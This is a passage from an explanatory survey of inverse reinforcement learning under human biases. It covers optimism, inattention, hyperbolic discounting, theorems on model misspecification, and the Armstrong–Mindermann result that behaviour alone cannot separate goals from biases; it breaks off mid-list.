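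At ω = 0 the person sees the true odds. If an action is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 2 or one worth 0, a person with ω = 1 believes the good outcome has an 88 percent chance, and a pessimist with ω = −1 gives it 12 percent.

The illusion of control is a related bias that makes people overestimate how much they can influence random events. Chan and colleagues model it by raising the probability of each outcome to a power n, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. On a grid where a step goes the intended way 80 percent of the time and to each side 10 percent of the time, a person with n = 2 expects to go the intended way 97 percent of the time.

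Optimism would cause problems for the method of Reddy and colleagues, which learns a person's beliefs from practice tasks and assumes they are the same in every task. An optimist's beliefs depend on what they want, so beliefs learned on a task where red squares are good won't carry over to one where red squares are bad.

### Limited attention and memory

People also plan badly because they overlook things. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who notices only a subset C of the objects on the road and then plans as if the others weren't there. Noticing a set of objects has a net value equal to how well the resulting plan really works, minus one for each object the driver has to keep in mind. The driver attends to the set C with probability

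P(C) ∝ exp(net value of C + Σ λᵢ × nᵢ(C))

Here nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in the set, and λᵢ measures the driver's tendency to notice that type. A driver from southern California might have a negative λ for ice.

If noticing an ice patch improves the plan by 5 and carries a penalty of 1, an unbiased driver notices it about 98 percent of the time, but a driver with λ = −10 for ice almost never does. If noticing a parked car improves the plan by 60, a λ of −10 makes no visible difference, because the driver still nearly always notices the car. Consistent with this, when Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid and estimated their habits from 125 drives each, they recovered the habits for cones and ice well, but the habit for parked cars, which were the most dangerous to hit, was harder to estimate.

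They also tested whether standard IRL could imitate an inattentive driver by inferring a reward for driving on ice, and it could not. The simulated driver used two ice patches about equally, while the best-fitting IRL model visited mainly one, behaved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. As in the Ellsberg paradox, the bias produced behavior that an unbiased planner with unusual preferences could not match.

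The method also worked in ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving per person, but the drivers whose habits it inferred were again simulated. It takes the reward function as given, so it infers only the bias, and it assumes that a driver never notices anything new partway through a drive.

*More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models forgetting in a similar way. Its simulated people plan sensibly from a fading memory of what they have seen, and the machine watches them and estimates how fast that memory fades. In a navigation task, the machine recovered the true rate from fewer than 100 steps.

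### Inferring the preference and the bias together

When the strength of a bias is unknown, the machine has to infer it along with the preference. Evans and colleagues do this for walkers like Alice and Beth, and also infer whether the walker discounts at all and which places the walker believes are open. Each place has one value on arrival and another a step later, so a place can be especially tempting up close. The machine starts with a uniform prior over a grid of possible values and scores each combination by how well it predicts the walk.

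The computer infers from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than a donut, or she would not have set out for it. But it can't be worth much more, or she would have walked past the store. In the invented example above, with a donut worth 6 and k = 1, the cafe must be worth between 7.8 and 12. Beth's route also passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed and she may not know that, another possible explanation for her long detour is that she was heading there and settled for the cafe.

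Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people first saw the walker go to the cafe twice and then rated explanations for the new walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In another, 71 people saw one of the two walks with no background and wrote their own explanations. The computer's three most plausible kinds of explanation for each walk matched the people's. Both rankings put false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation, since temptation explains these walks only if the values fall in a narrow range.

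In the last experiment, 50 people judged the walker from the first section who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. Of these, 54 percent thought the walker preferred the cafe. That is close to the computer's probability of 0.59, although the probability is a degree of belief rather than a share of people. With a reported margin of 7 points, 54 percent isn't clearly a majority. But if people had taken the more frequent choice to be the preferred one, nearly all of them would have said donuts.

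Agreement with human judges shows that the method's inferences about temptation are roughly those people make, but it doesn't show that they are right, because the walkers were fictional and had no true preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

### How a known bias can help

Chan and colleagues avoided that problem by simulating people whose reward functions they had chosen. They tested how much a machine could learn from each kind of person if it had the exact planner for that person. They built 20 small random worlds, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions, and measured how much probability the machine assigned to the true one.

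Every type of bias tested except one had some strength at which the machine learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. The researchers had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. The exception was a model of loss aversion, in which losses weigh more than gains. With the longest demonstrations, strong optimism was the most informative bias.

A biased person's choices can tell us more about what they want than a rational person's, because a rational person often does the same thing whatever they want. In a grid with a hole in the ice, a large reward and a small one, a rational person goes around the hole to the large reward whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes for the small reward only when it is worth 1, so we can infer its value from their route.

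Chan and colleagues prove the point with a single choice. Action A is worth some whole number from 1 to N, and action B is worth 0. A rational person always picks A, so the machine learns nothing about the number, even from unlimited data. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 picks A 73 percent of the time if A is worth 1, 88 percent if it is worth 2, and 95 percent if it is worth 3. Each number gives a different percentage, so the machine can identify the number exactly if it knows the choice probabilities.

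The proof assumes that the machine has those probabilities, and estimating them can take a lot of data. For example, a person picks B about once in 150 choices if A is worth 5, and about once in 400 if A is worth 6.

Chan and colleagues also measured the effect for the myopic driver from the first section, using four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. The probability that the machine gave the true reward function, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was about 50 percent when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44 percent for five steps, and 25 percent for seven, which is no better than guessing.

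*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that when people have to decide yes or no without knowing all the facts, their preferences are easier to identify if the decisions are more uncertain. For example, a doctor who treats a patient with a 20 percent chance of illness reveals that missing a case seems much worse to them than treating a healthy person, while treating a patient who is almost certainly ill reveals little about the doctor's preferences. The result also covers people who decide imperfectly.

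Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But the benefit depends on the robot having a precise model of the bias. With the wrong model, it can do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour entirely.

### People who are still learning

Mistakes that fade with practice need a different kind of model. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues give the example of a viewer who is still finding out which films they like. They assume only that the viewer is a "no-regret" learner, which means that

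Σ [r(best) − r(aₜ)] ≤ f(T)

The sum is the viewer's total loss over T evenings from not picking the best genre, and f(T) grows more slowly than T. If the total loss is 10 after 100 evenings and 100 after 10,000, the average loss per evening has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. The viewer can still make mistakes, but they become rarer or smaller.

A machine can find this viewer's favourite genre by recommending whatever they watched last. Each evening's recommendation loses the same amount as the viewer's choice the evening before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the machine's total loss is therefore at most f(T) + 1, where the 1 covers the first evening, when the machine has nothing to copy.

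But the machine can't learn the rest of the reward function this way. Suppose a viewer can choose a thriller or a comedy every evening and always picks the thriller. They have no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and comedies 0, or if both are worth ½. These two reward functions differ by half a unit for each genre, so whatever the machine guesses, it is at least a quarter of a unit off for some genre under one of them. The viewer's choices never distinguish the two functions, so the error adds up in proportion to the number of evenings. This matters as soon as the options change. If the service loses its thrillers, for example, the machine doesn't know whether the viewer would enjoy a comedy.

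The viewer's mistakes would help here if they followed a known pattern. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that approach the true rewards. If such a viewer has β = 1 and eventually watches thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent, then thrillers are worth ln 2 (0.69) more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln 3 (1.10) more than documentaries. The machine can estimate these differences from the share of evenings spent on each genre so far. The early, uninformed choices distort those shares, but the distortion shrinks as the number of evenings grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error in the inferred rewards shrinks towards zero if the viewer learns quickly enough. They do not establish whether their bounds on the error are the tightest possible.

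Neither result covers a lasting bias. If abstaining is worth 1 unit more than snacking, the night-time snacker of the previous section loses 1 unit on nine nights out of ten. The total loss grows in proportion to the number of nights, so the snacker is not a no-regret learner. A machine that copies last night's choice will usually offer a snack.

### Someone has to name the bias

Adding a bias to one of these methods can be easy. Evans and colleagues wrote their walkers as a short program in WebPPL, a programming language that automatically infers the causes of behaviour. Anyone who can describe a bias in a few lines of code can check for it this way, but the program can detect only the biases it has been given. Banerjee and colleagues chose the attention habits before they looked at any driving, and they note that where designers know too little to do this, the method would have to learn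 the habits from large amounts of data.

Modeling a bias also means deciding that the behavior is a bias. In an interview for Davey's *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (2018), Owain Evans gave the example of someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. This could be a failure of self-control, or the person might value living for the moment. Evans considers it difficult or even impossible in general to tell whether an action comes from a person's values or their biases. In the model of Alice and Beth, he and his colleagues had decided beforehand to treat discounting as a bias, by putting it in the planner instead of the reward function.

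## What a wrong model of the person does to the inferred goal

Every error model described so far simplifies how people behave, so a machine that uses one will be at least slightly wrong about the person it learns from. This mismatch between the assumed model and the person's real behaviour is called misspecification. Its effect on the inferred goal can range from barely changing it to reversing it.

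### A hyperbolic discounter taken for a careless one

Suppose Alice sets off for the cafe every day and sometimes gives in to donuts at the store on the way. As before, the cafe is worth 10 to her and a donut 6, and she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step. One step from the store, with the cafe still three steps away, the donut feels worth 3 and the cafe 2.5. If she makes a Boltzmann choice between these felt values with β = 1, she goes into the store on 62 percent of days.

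A machine watches her at this spot for months. It assumes that she doesn't discount and errs only at random, also with β = 1. Her log-odds of choosing the donut are 0.5, so the machine concludes that a donut is worth 0.5 more to her than the cafe, when it is really worth 4 less. The machine's model predicts her choices at the store perfectly, so watching her there for longer will never reveal the mistake.

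The mistake causes harm when the machine acts in a new setting. Suppose it starts ordering Alice's lunch the day before. Both meals are then equally far off, so the temptation is gone. But the machine orders donuts, and her regret is 4 per lunch.

A better model would have reduced the error. Suppose the machine knows that a donut is worth 6 and assumes hyperbolic discounting of strength k. From the same 62 percent, it infers that the cafe is worth (1 + 3k) × (6/(1 + k) − 0.5).

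| Assumed k | Inferred value of the cafe (true value 10) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 8 |

Any k between about 0.05 and 6.6 puts the cafe ahead of donuts. Designers who consider discounting as a possible bias can therefore badly misjudge its strength and still learn which meal Alice prefers, but those who have never heard of it can only use the model in the first row.

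Steinhardt and Evans described the general problem in 2017. They argued that machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe but less useful for quantities that nobody observes, such as a person's preferences and beliefs. They also worried about records that follow each person only briefly. A week of data might show a student revising every evening but end before the exam that explains it. Watching Alice for longer would also help, because at the start of her walk she heads towards the cafe, which a donut lover would not do.

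Biases are only one source of misspecification. A machine can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing among. Mistakes about the options are sometimes catastrophic, according to earlier work reviewed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

### A small model error can still ruin the inference

In the table, the inferred value approaches 10 as the assumed k approaches 1. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, bringing the model closer to the person also reduced the error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, investigated whether this is true in general. In their set-up, the reward function depends on one or more unknown numbers θ, such as the value of a goal square. The machine picks the value θ̂ that makes the observed actions most probable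 under its model, and the reward error is the squared distance between θ̂ and the true value θ*.

They measure the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the real probability that the person takes action a, and q(a) is the probability that the machine's model predicts for someone with the same reward function. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Alice chooses the donut 62 percent of the time, while the noise-only model predicts 1.8 percent for someone with her tastes, so the divergence is about 1.85. The comparison has to use her true tastes because the model fits her choices perfectly when it uses the wrong tastes that the machine inferred.

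Hong and colleagues first prove a negative result. It applies to any task with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle. Take any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any ε > 0. There is then a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε, in every state and for every reward function, and whose most likely actions are exactly the observed ones, but for whom

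‖θ̂ − θ*‖² > ½ × sup ‖θ − θ′‖²

The right-hand side is half the largest squared distance between any two candidate values. (This constant is slightly too strong. If θ̂ lies in the middle of an interval, no squared error can exceed a quarter of that maximum. The argument still works with ¼ in place of ½.)

The proof constructs a person who follows the model everywhere except in tiny intervals around the observed actions. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers give the highest reward if θ is near 1, and low numbers do if θ is near 0. The person departs from the model only when θ is below 0.001, when they are a billion times more likely than it predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around one particular number. Suppose that number is 1 and the machine sees the person choose it. The machine infers that θ is near 1, when it is really near 0. If the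 interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, the person chooses a number inside it less than once in a million tries, so their behaviour is almost identical to what the model predicts.

Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, since the person's bias would have to affect exactly the actions the machine observed. Those actions are the most likely ones only in the sense that they have the highest probability density. A typical set of observations from this person would contain none of them.

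### When a better model guarantees a better inference

Their positive result needs two assumptions. One is that a single value of θ fits the data best. The other is that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in θ, both for the real person and for the model. If we plot this logarithm against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as the parabola −cx²/2 for some constant c > 0. Under these assumptions,

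E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL]

The left side is the average reward error over the datasets the person might produce. The right side is the divergence at the person's true reward function, averaged over the states they visit, so halving the divergence halves the bound.

The reasoning is simplest with unlimited data, where the machine selects θ̂ over θ* because θ̂ fits the person's actions better. No model can predict those actions better, on average, than their real probabilities do, so the advantage in fit is at most the KL divergence. Strong concavity means that a value at distance x from θ̂ fits worse by at least cx²/2, so θ* can't be far from θ̂ unless the divergence is large.

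Hong and colleagues illustrate concavity with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate will never make them switch to vanilla. In general, once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it must not become more attractive as θ rises further. This fails in a simple case they give, where a person in the centre of a 3-by-3 grid goes up with a probability proportional to exp(max(θ, 10 − θ)), as if two prizes lay that way, one worth θ and the other 10 − θ. Going up is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. The example shows that the condition can fail without any contrived bias. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

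Even when the condition holds, the bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose we know that the cafe is worth between 1 and 11 to Alice. The largest c that works for both her and the noise-only model is about 0.0035, so the bound on the squared error is about 1,050. The actual squared error is 4.5², or about 20, and it could not exceed 100 because the range is only 10 wide.

For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself. If the person discounts with the factor γ* and the machine assumes γ̂, then

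E[KL] ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*))

|A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. A divergence of 1.85 was enough to reverse Alice's tastes. There is a similar bound for people with wrong beliefs about what their actions do. Both bounds guarantee that the error vanishes as the model improves, but they don't guarantee that it is small for any realistic model.

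The experimental results are more encouraging than the constants. Hong and colleagues simulated people on three 8-by-4 grids with walls, lava, a distant goal worth 3, and a closer stopping point worth 1. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in a different direction. The machine was given everything except the value of the goal, and it had to pick that value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In all three grids, the reward error was small when the divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

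The results were similar in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues used. The machine inferred the horizontal position of the landing pad, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 10,000 observations at a time. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways or were still learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a neural network to imitate them. The imitated players tended to neglect gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a near-optimal pilot as the machine's model of the player, then mixed in more and more of the imitated human policy. The reward error fell steadily, with no sign that a small remaining mismatch could cause a large error.

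This is good evidence that ordinary biases don't behave like the contrived one in the negative theorem. But mixing in the correct answer is the most favourable way to improve a model. Researchers who don't know the bias have to guess which changes are improvements, and they can't tell from behaviour alone. In every experiment, the machine also had to infer only one unknown number.

### Which mistakes leave the goal intact

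Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the machine to assign any reward to any step, and ask which modelling errors do no damage. They assume unlimited data, so the machine knows the person's whole policy. Let f be the assumed model, a rule that turns each reward function into a policy, and let g be the rule the person actually follows. A person with the reward function R* produces the policy g(R*), and the machine infers some R̂ such that f(R̂) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if every such R̂ is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that the machine would infer a reward function equivalent to R* if f were correct, that f can produce every policy g can, and that f and g differ.

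*Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate explain that the stricter standard suits complex environments, where a machine often can't find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

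| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| The person never errs | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best actions stay the most likely | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model's entry in the middle column comes from an exact result about a set F of models. A model is in F if the person takes every action with positive probability and, in every state, the most probable actions are exactly the optimal ones. Suppose f is in F and can produce every policy that gives all actions positive probability, as the Boltzmann model can. Then f is robust to g, by the weaker standard, if and only if g is in F and differs from f.

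This theorem makes the distinction between random error and bias precise. People can be more careless when they are tired, or make errors in proportions that don't fit the Boltzmann formula, and the machine will still find the best policy as long as their most frequent action in every state is the best one. Alice fails this test at the door of the donut store, and so does the night-time snacker from the second section. A biased person can still pass if the bias is too weak to change their most frequent action. If the cafe were worth 13 to Alice, it would feel worth 3.25 at the door, against 3 for the donut, and she would choose it more often than not. The machine would then correctly infer that she prefers the cafe, but it would estimate the difference in value as 0.25 instead of 7.

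By the stricter standard, a wrong β is the only harmless error in the Boltzmann model, because it rescales the rewards without changing their ranking. This holds even if the error in β varies from one reward function to another. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does real damage, but their machine had only five pieces of feedback to learn from, whereas the whole policy shows how rare each mistake is.

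A machine that assumes people never err can't work out from a person's best actions how they would rank the others, even if the assumption is true. To recover even the best policies, it has to assume that the person takes every optimal action with nonzero probability, and this model isn't robust to any misspecification.

The third model in the table assumes that people maximize their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Skalse and Abate justify it with the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. A traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may do better on the direct train, and the bonus roughly captures this because it favours plans that still work after an unplanned step. By the stricter standard, this model tolerates a wrong weight on the bonus but no other error.

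### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even by the weaker standard, because rewards at different times can cancel out. Consider someone who can go straight home, which is worth 1 to them, or stop at a bar first, which they neither enjoy nor regret. They go home. Their discount factor is 0.90, but the machine assumes 0.91. The machine could correctly infer that the bar is worth 0 to them, but it could also infer that they value the bar at 910 and the hangover one step later at −1,000. With a discount factor of 0.91, the hangover counts for −910 and exactly cancels the pleasure, so this explanation fits just as well. But if the machine then plans with the person's real factor of 0.90, the hangover counts for only −900, so the bar is worth 10 and the machine recommends it over going home.

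Moving the two factors closer together doesn't remove the problem. If the machine assumes 0.901, a bar worth 9,010 and a hangover of −10,000 produce the same reversal.

Changes that cancel in this way are called potential shaping. They have the form

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ can be any function of the state. In the example, Φ is 1,000 at the bar and 0 elsewhere. Potential shaping with a person's own discount factor never changes how they rank policies, so nearly any sensible model predicts the same behaviour before and after it. Skalse and Abate prove that every model with this property fails when the discount factor is wrong, provided that the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state. They call the result quite surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

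The same holds when the machine is wrong about what the person's actions lead to, or about what the person believes they lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands on the square to the right, the one diagonally above it or the one diagonally below it, with equal probability. Suppose one person gains 1 from any of these three moves, while another loses 1 from moving straight right but gains 2 from either diagonal. Each person's rewards for moving left are the negatives of their rewards for moving right. Stepping right gains both people 1 on average, so both do it. On dry ground, where every step lands where they aim it, the first person would still go right, but the second would go left. A machine that wrongly assumes the ground is dry cannot tell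 them apart.

### Measuring how wrong the goal is

These results might seem too strict, because they treat a trivial swap in the ranking like a complete reversal. The 2024 paper therefore uses a distance called STARC to measure how far apart two reward functions are. STARC replaces each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and by redistributing reward among an action's possible results without changing the average. It then rescales both replacements to length 1 and halves the straight-line distance between them.

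The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs lie near 0.5, so an inferred reward function at that distance from the true one is about as good as a random one. If the distance is small, the worst-case regret must also be small compared with the gap between the best and worst policies. If it is large, some choice based on the wrong reward function is certain to lead to high regret.

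A model f is then ε-robust to g if f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, with side conditions like those above. If f gives the same policy only to reward functions at distance zero, as the Boltzmann model does, Skalse and Abate show that f is ε-robust to g if and only if g differs from f and g(R) = f(t(R)) for some rule t that moves every reward function by at most ε. In other words, the machine infers a reward function close to the true one if the person always acts as its model predicts for someone with slightly different tastes. But at the door of the donut store, Alice acts as the noise-only model predicts for someone with the opposite tastes.

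The earlier results are no weaker when we measure the distance between rewards. If a model is unaffected by potential shaping with its own discount factor, and the assumed factor differs at all from the real one, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions matter, whichever discount factor we use to compare the rewards. The theorem for wrong beliefs about the effects of actions has the same form and threshold.

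A further theorem concerns small changes in behaviour, whatever their cause. It covers every continuous model, meaning one in which a small enough change in the rewards makes only a small change in the policy. If the person's policy may deviate even slightly from the predicted one, such a model can't guarantee any error bound below 1. For example, a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 who values tea at 0.001 more than coffee picks tea 50.025 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.975 percent of the time. Their behaviour differs by only one choice in 2,000, although their goals are opposite. Requiring all reward functions to be of the same size doesn't help, because large rewards can cancel, like the bar and the hangover, and leave a person nearly indifferent.

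This last theorem is less alarming than it sounds because STARC rescales all rewards. Reversing the preference of someone who is almost indifferent between tea and coffee therefore counts as the worst possible error, even though it would barely affect them.

### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Hong and colleagues proved that the error in the inferred goal shrinks in proportion to the error in the assumed discount factor, while Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor can make the inferred goal worthless. Both results are correct, and they don't contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions.

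The biggest difference is whether the data point to a single reward function. In the bar example, the machine can raise the value of the bar and worsen the hangover together without changing how well its explanation fits. Because the fit is flat in that direction, no positive c exists and the bound of 2/c doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues assumed such ambiguity away to study misspecification separately. In their experiments, the only unknown was the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so the machine couldn't offset one change with another. Skalse and Abate object that real problems almost always have this ambiguity. They show that with a correct model it does no harm as long as the machine uses the inferred rewards in the environment where it learned them, but it can do harm if the discount factor is wrong or the environment is new.

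They also measure the reward error differently. Squared distance can be misleadingly large or small. Values of 1,000 and 600 for the cafe and a donut are very far from 10 and 6 but describe the same preference. Values of 0.01 and 0 are very close to 0 and 0.01 but describe the opposite preference. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist, but they chose a distance between parameters because nobody knows in advance where the machine will use what it learned, and some environments magnify even a tiny disagreement between two reward functions.

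Finally, the positive theorem of Hong and colleagues holds on average over the data a person might produce, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward function. A single bad pair of reward functions makes a model fail their test, even if the model works for most people. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the test to plausible reward functions. If the true reward function is plausible with probability 1 − δ, and the machine infers only plausible ones, then robustness within that set protects the person with probability 1 − δ. In the bar example, it would be enough to know that nobody enjoys a drink 910 times as much as getting home. Designers can therefore use knowledge of what people could want to make up for some ignorance of how people err. But the set they allow must contain the true reward function, and checking that is hard for the same reasons as checking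 the model of errors.

Hong and colleagues see their results as a reason to keep improving models of people, while Skalse and Abate advise using IRL cautiously, inspecting the inferred rewards and combining demonstrations with other kinds of data. Skalse and Abate's theorems on the discount factor cover people who discount exponentially at the wrong rate. They left open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounters like Alice.

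### People who are more or less random than the machine assumes

A wrong β does far less harm than a wrong discount factor. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that chooses the conditions in which a person demonstrates a task, such as icy or dry ground. This reduces the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate exploit, because two people who behave alike on ice may behave differently on dry ground. In simulations, the machine needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn rewards that transferred equally well to different conditions.

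In their main analysis, Villin and colleagues assume that the person's degree of randomness is known. They then drop this assumption. If the person's true rationality parameter is β* and the machine uses β, it learns the right rewards multiplied by β*/β, provided that the rescaled rewards are still within the range it allows. The added loss is at most (β*/β − 1)² times a constant that depends on the task. If the person is 10 percent more consistent than assumed, the added loss is at most 0.01 times that constant, and if the person is 50 percent more consistent, it is at most 0.25 times. Skalse and Abate would count this as no error, since the ranking of policies doesn't change. Villin and colleagues count it as a loss because they also give credit for randomness, and a machine with inflated rewards acts less randomly than it should.

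More demonstrations reduce the machine's uncertainty about the rewards but not this extra loss. The same guarantee covers anyone who behaves in all the available conditions like someone with a single, slightly different reward function, such as a demonstrator who has slightly misunderstood the task. It doesn't cover Alice, because no single pair of values for the two meals accounts for her behaviour. At the start of her walk she chooses like someone who prefers the cafe, but at the door of the store she chooses like someone who prefers donuts.

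## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

Christiano used a thought experiment, which he called the easy goal inference problem, to examine whether enough data would reveal the right model of a person. Suppose a computer has unlimited processing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought that researchers had made very little progress even on this version.

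A machine with a complete table of what a person does in every situation could imitate them perfectly, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, it needs a model of their errors so that it can separate the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to discard. Machine-learning researchers usually prefer the model that predicts more accurately, but that standard doesn't help here because the table already predicts everything. Christiano expected the problem to matter for designing a city or running a company, but not much for a task like driving, where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is good enough.

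### One policy, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a theorem that formalises this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume that the machine is given the person's whole policy and only has to decompose it into a planner and a reward function.

Suppose the night-time snacker from earlier always abstains by day and always snacks at night. There are two states, day and night, with two actions in each. At least four decompositions into goals and biases fit this behaviour.

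| Planner | Abstain by day | Snack by day | Abstain at night | Snack at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Abstains by day and snacks at night, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the highest reward by day, always snacks at night | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are the rewards that go with each planner. In the top row, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. In the second, they want the opposite and always choose wrongly. In the third, they want nothing and act from reflex. Most of us would find the bottom row the most plausible, where the person would like to abstain but gives in at night. A machine in charge of the kitchen would leave snacks out at night if it relied on the top row and lock them away if it relied on the bottom one.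 But all four rows predict the same behaviour, so watching the person for longer can't help the machine choose between them.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. Conversely, for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, some reward function R gives p(R) = π, by the definition of "can produce". Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out a planner only if that planner could never have produced the behaviour.

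We can see the effect on Bayesian inference by counting. If each of the four rewards must be 0 or 1, there are 16 possible reward functions. There are also four possible policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function, so there are 4^16 planners, or about 4.3 billion. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners produce the snacker's policy. A machine that considers all planners equally likely will therefore give this policy a probability of ¼ under every reward function, so observing the policy will not change its beliefs about what the person wants.

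Watching someone in several environments can narrow down their reward function if they always act optimally, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it may not help when the person's rationality is unknown. If we also watched the snacker on holiday and in a house with no food, we would only add columns to the table, and we could fill them in using the same four recipes.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about this result, draws a comparison with physics. Suppose someone proposes that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity, and engineers could use either one because their predictions are the same. Two explanations of a person's behaviour can also fit equally well, but a machine that acts on the inferred goal will do very different things depending on which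 explanation it accepts.

### How much a machine can lose

If behaviour doesn't reveal the reward function, a machine might at least look for a policy that is tolerable whatever the person wants. There is a limit to how well this can work. Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of following π when the true reward function is R. For any policy π that the machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

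So for some possible goal, the machine's regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have under any goal.

The bound comes from comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R. Under R, the policy's regret is the gap between the highest achievable total reward and the policy's own total. Under −R, it is the gap between the policy's total, still measured by R, and the lowest achievable one. The two gaps add up to the distance from lowest to highest, so at least one is half that distance or more. Choosing the R that makes this distance greatest gives the bound.

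In the day-and-night example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 4, because a wrong choice can reduce the reward by up to 2 in each state. A machine that decides by tossing a coin has an average regret of at most 2, half the worst case, and no policy can guarantee less.

Everitt and colleagues proved this bound in 2017 for machines whose reward signal might be corrupted, and Armstrong and Mindermann applied it to human behaviour. Their paper was accepted by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), which published its reviews. One reviewer remarked that this step could not have taken much work and considered the argument about simplicity to be the paper's main contribution.

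### Why the simplest explanation is no better

The theorem's problem seems similar to one scientists face when they fit curves to data, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. Scientists deal with that by preferring simple curves, and a machine could likewise prefer simple decompositions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. A machine with a simplicity prior gives x a probability proportional to 2^(−K(x)), so each extra bit of program length halves the probability.

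They show in three steps that this prior does not remove the strange explanations.

1. Any decomposition (p, R) contains the policy, because a program that has p and R only needs a short extra instruction to apply one to the other. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a few bits.
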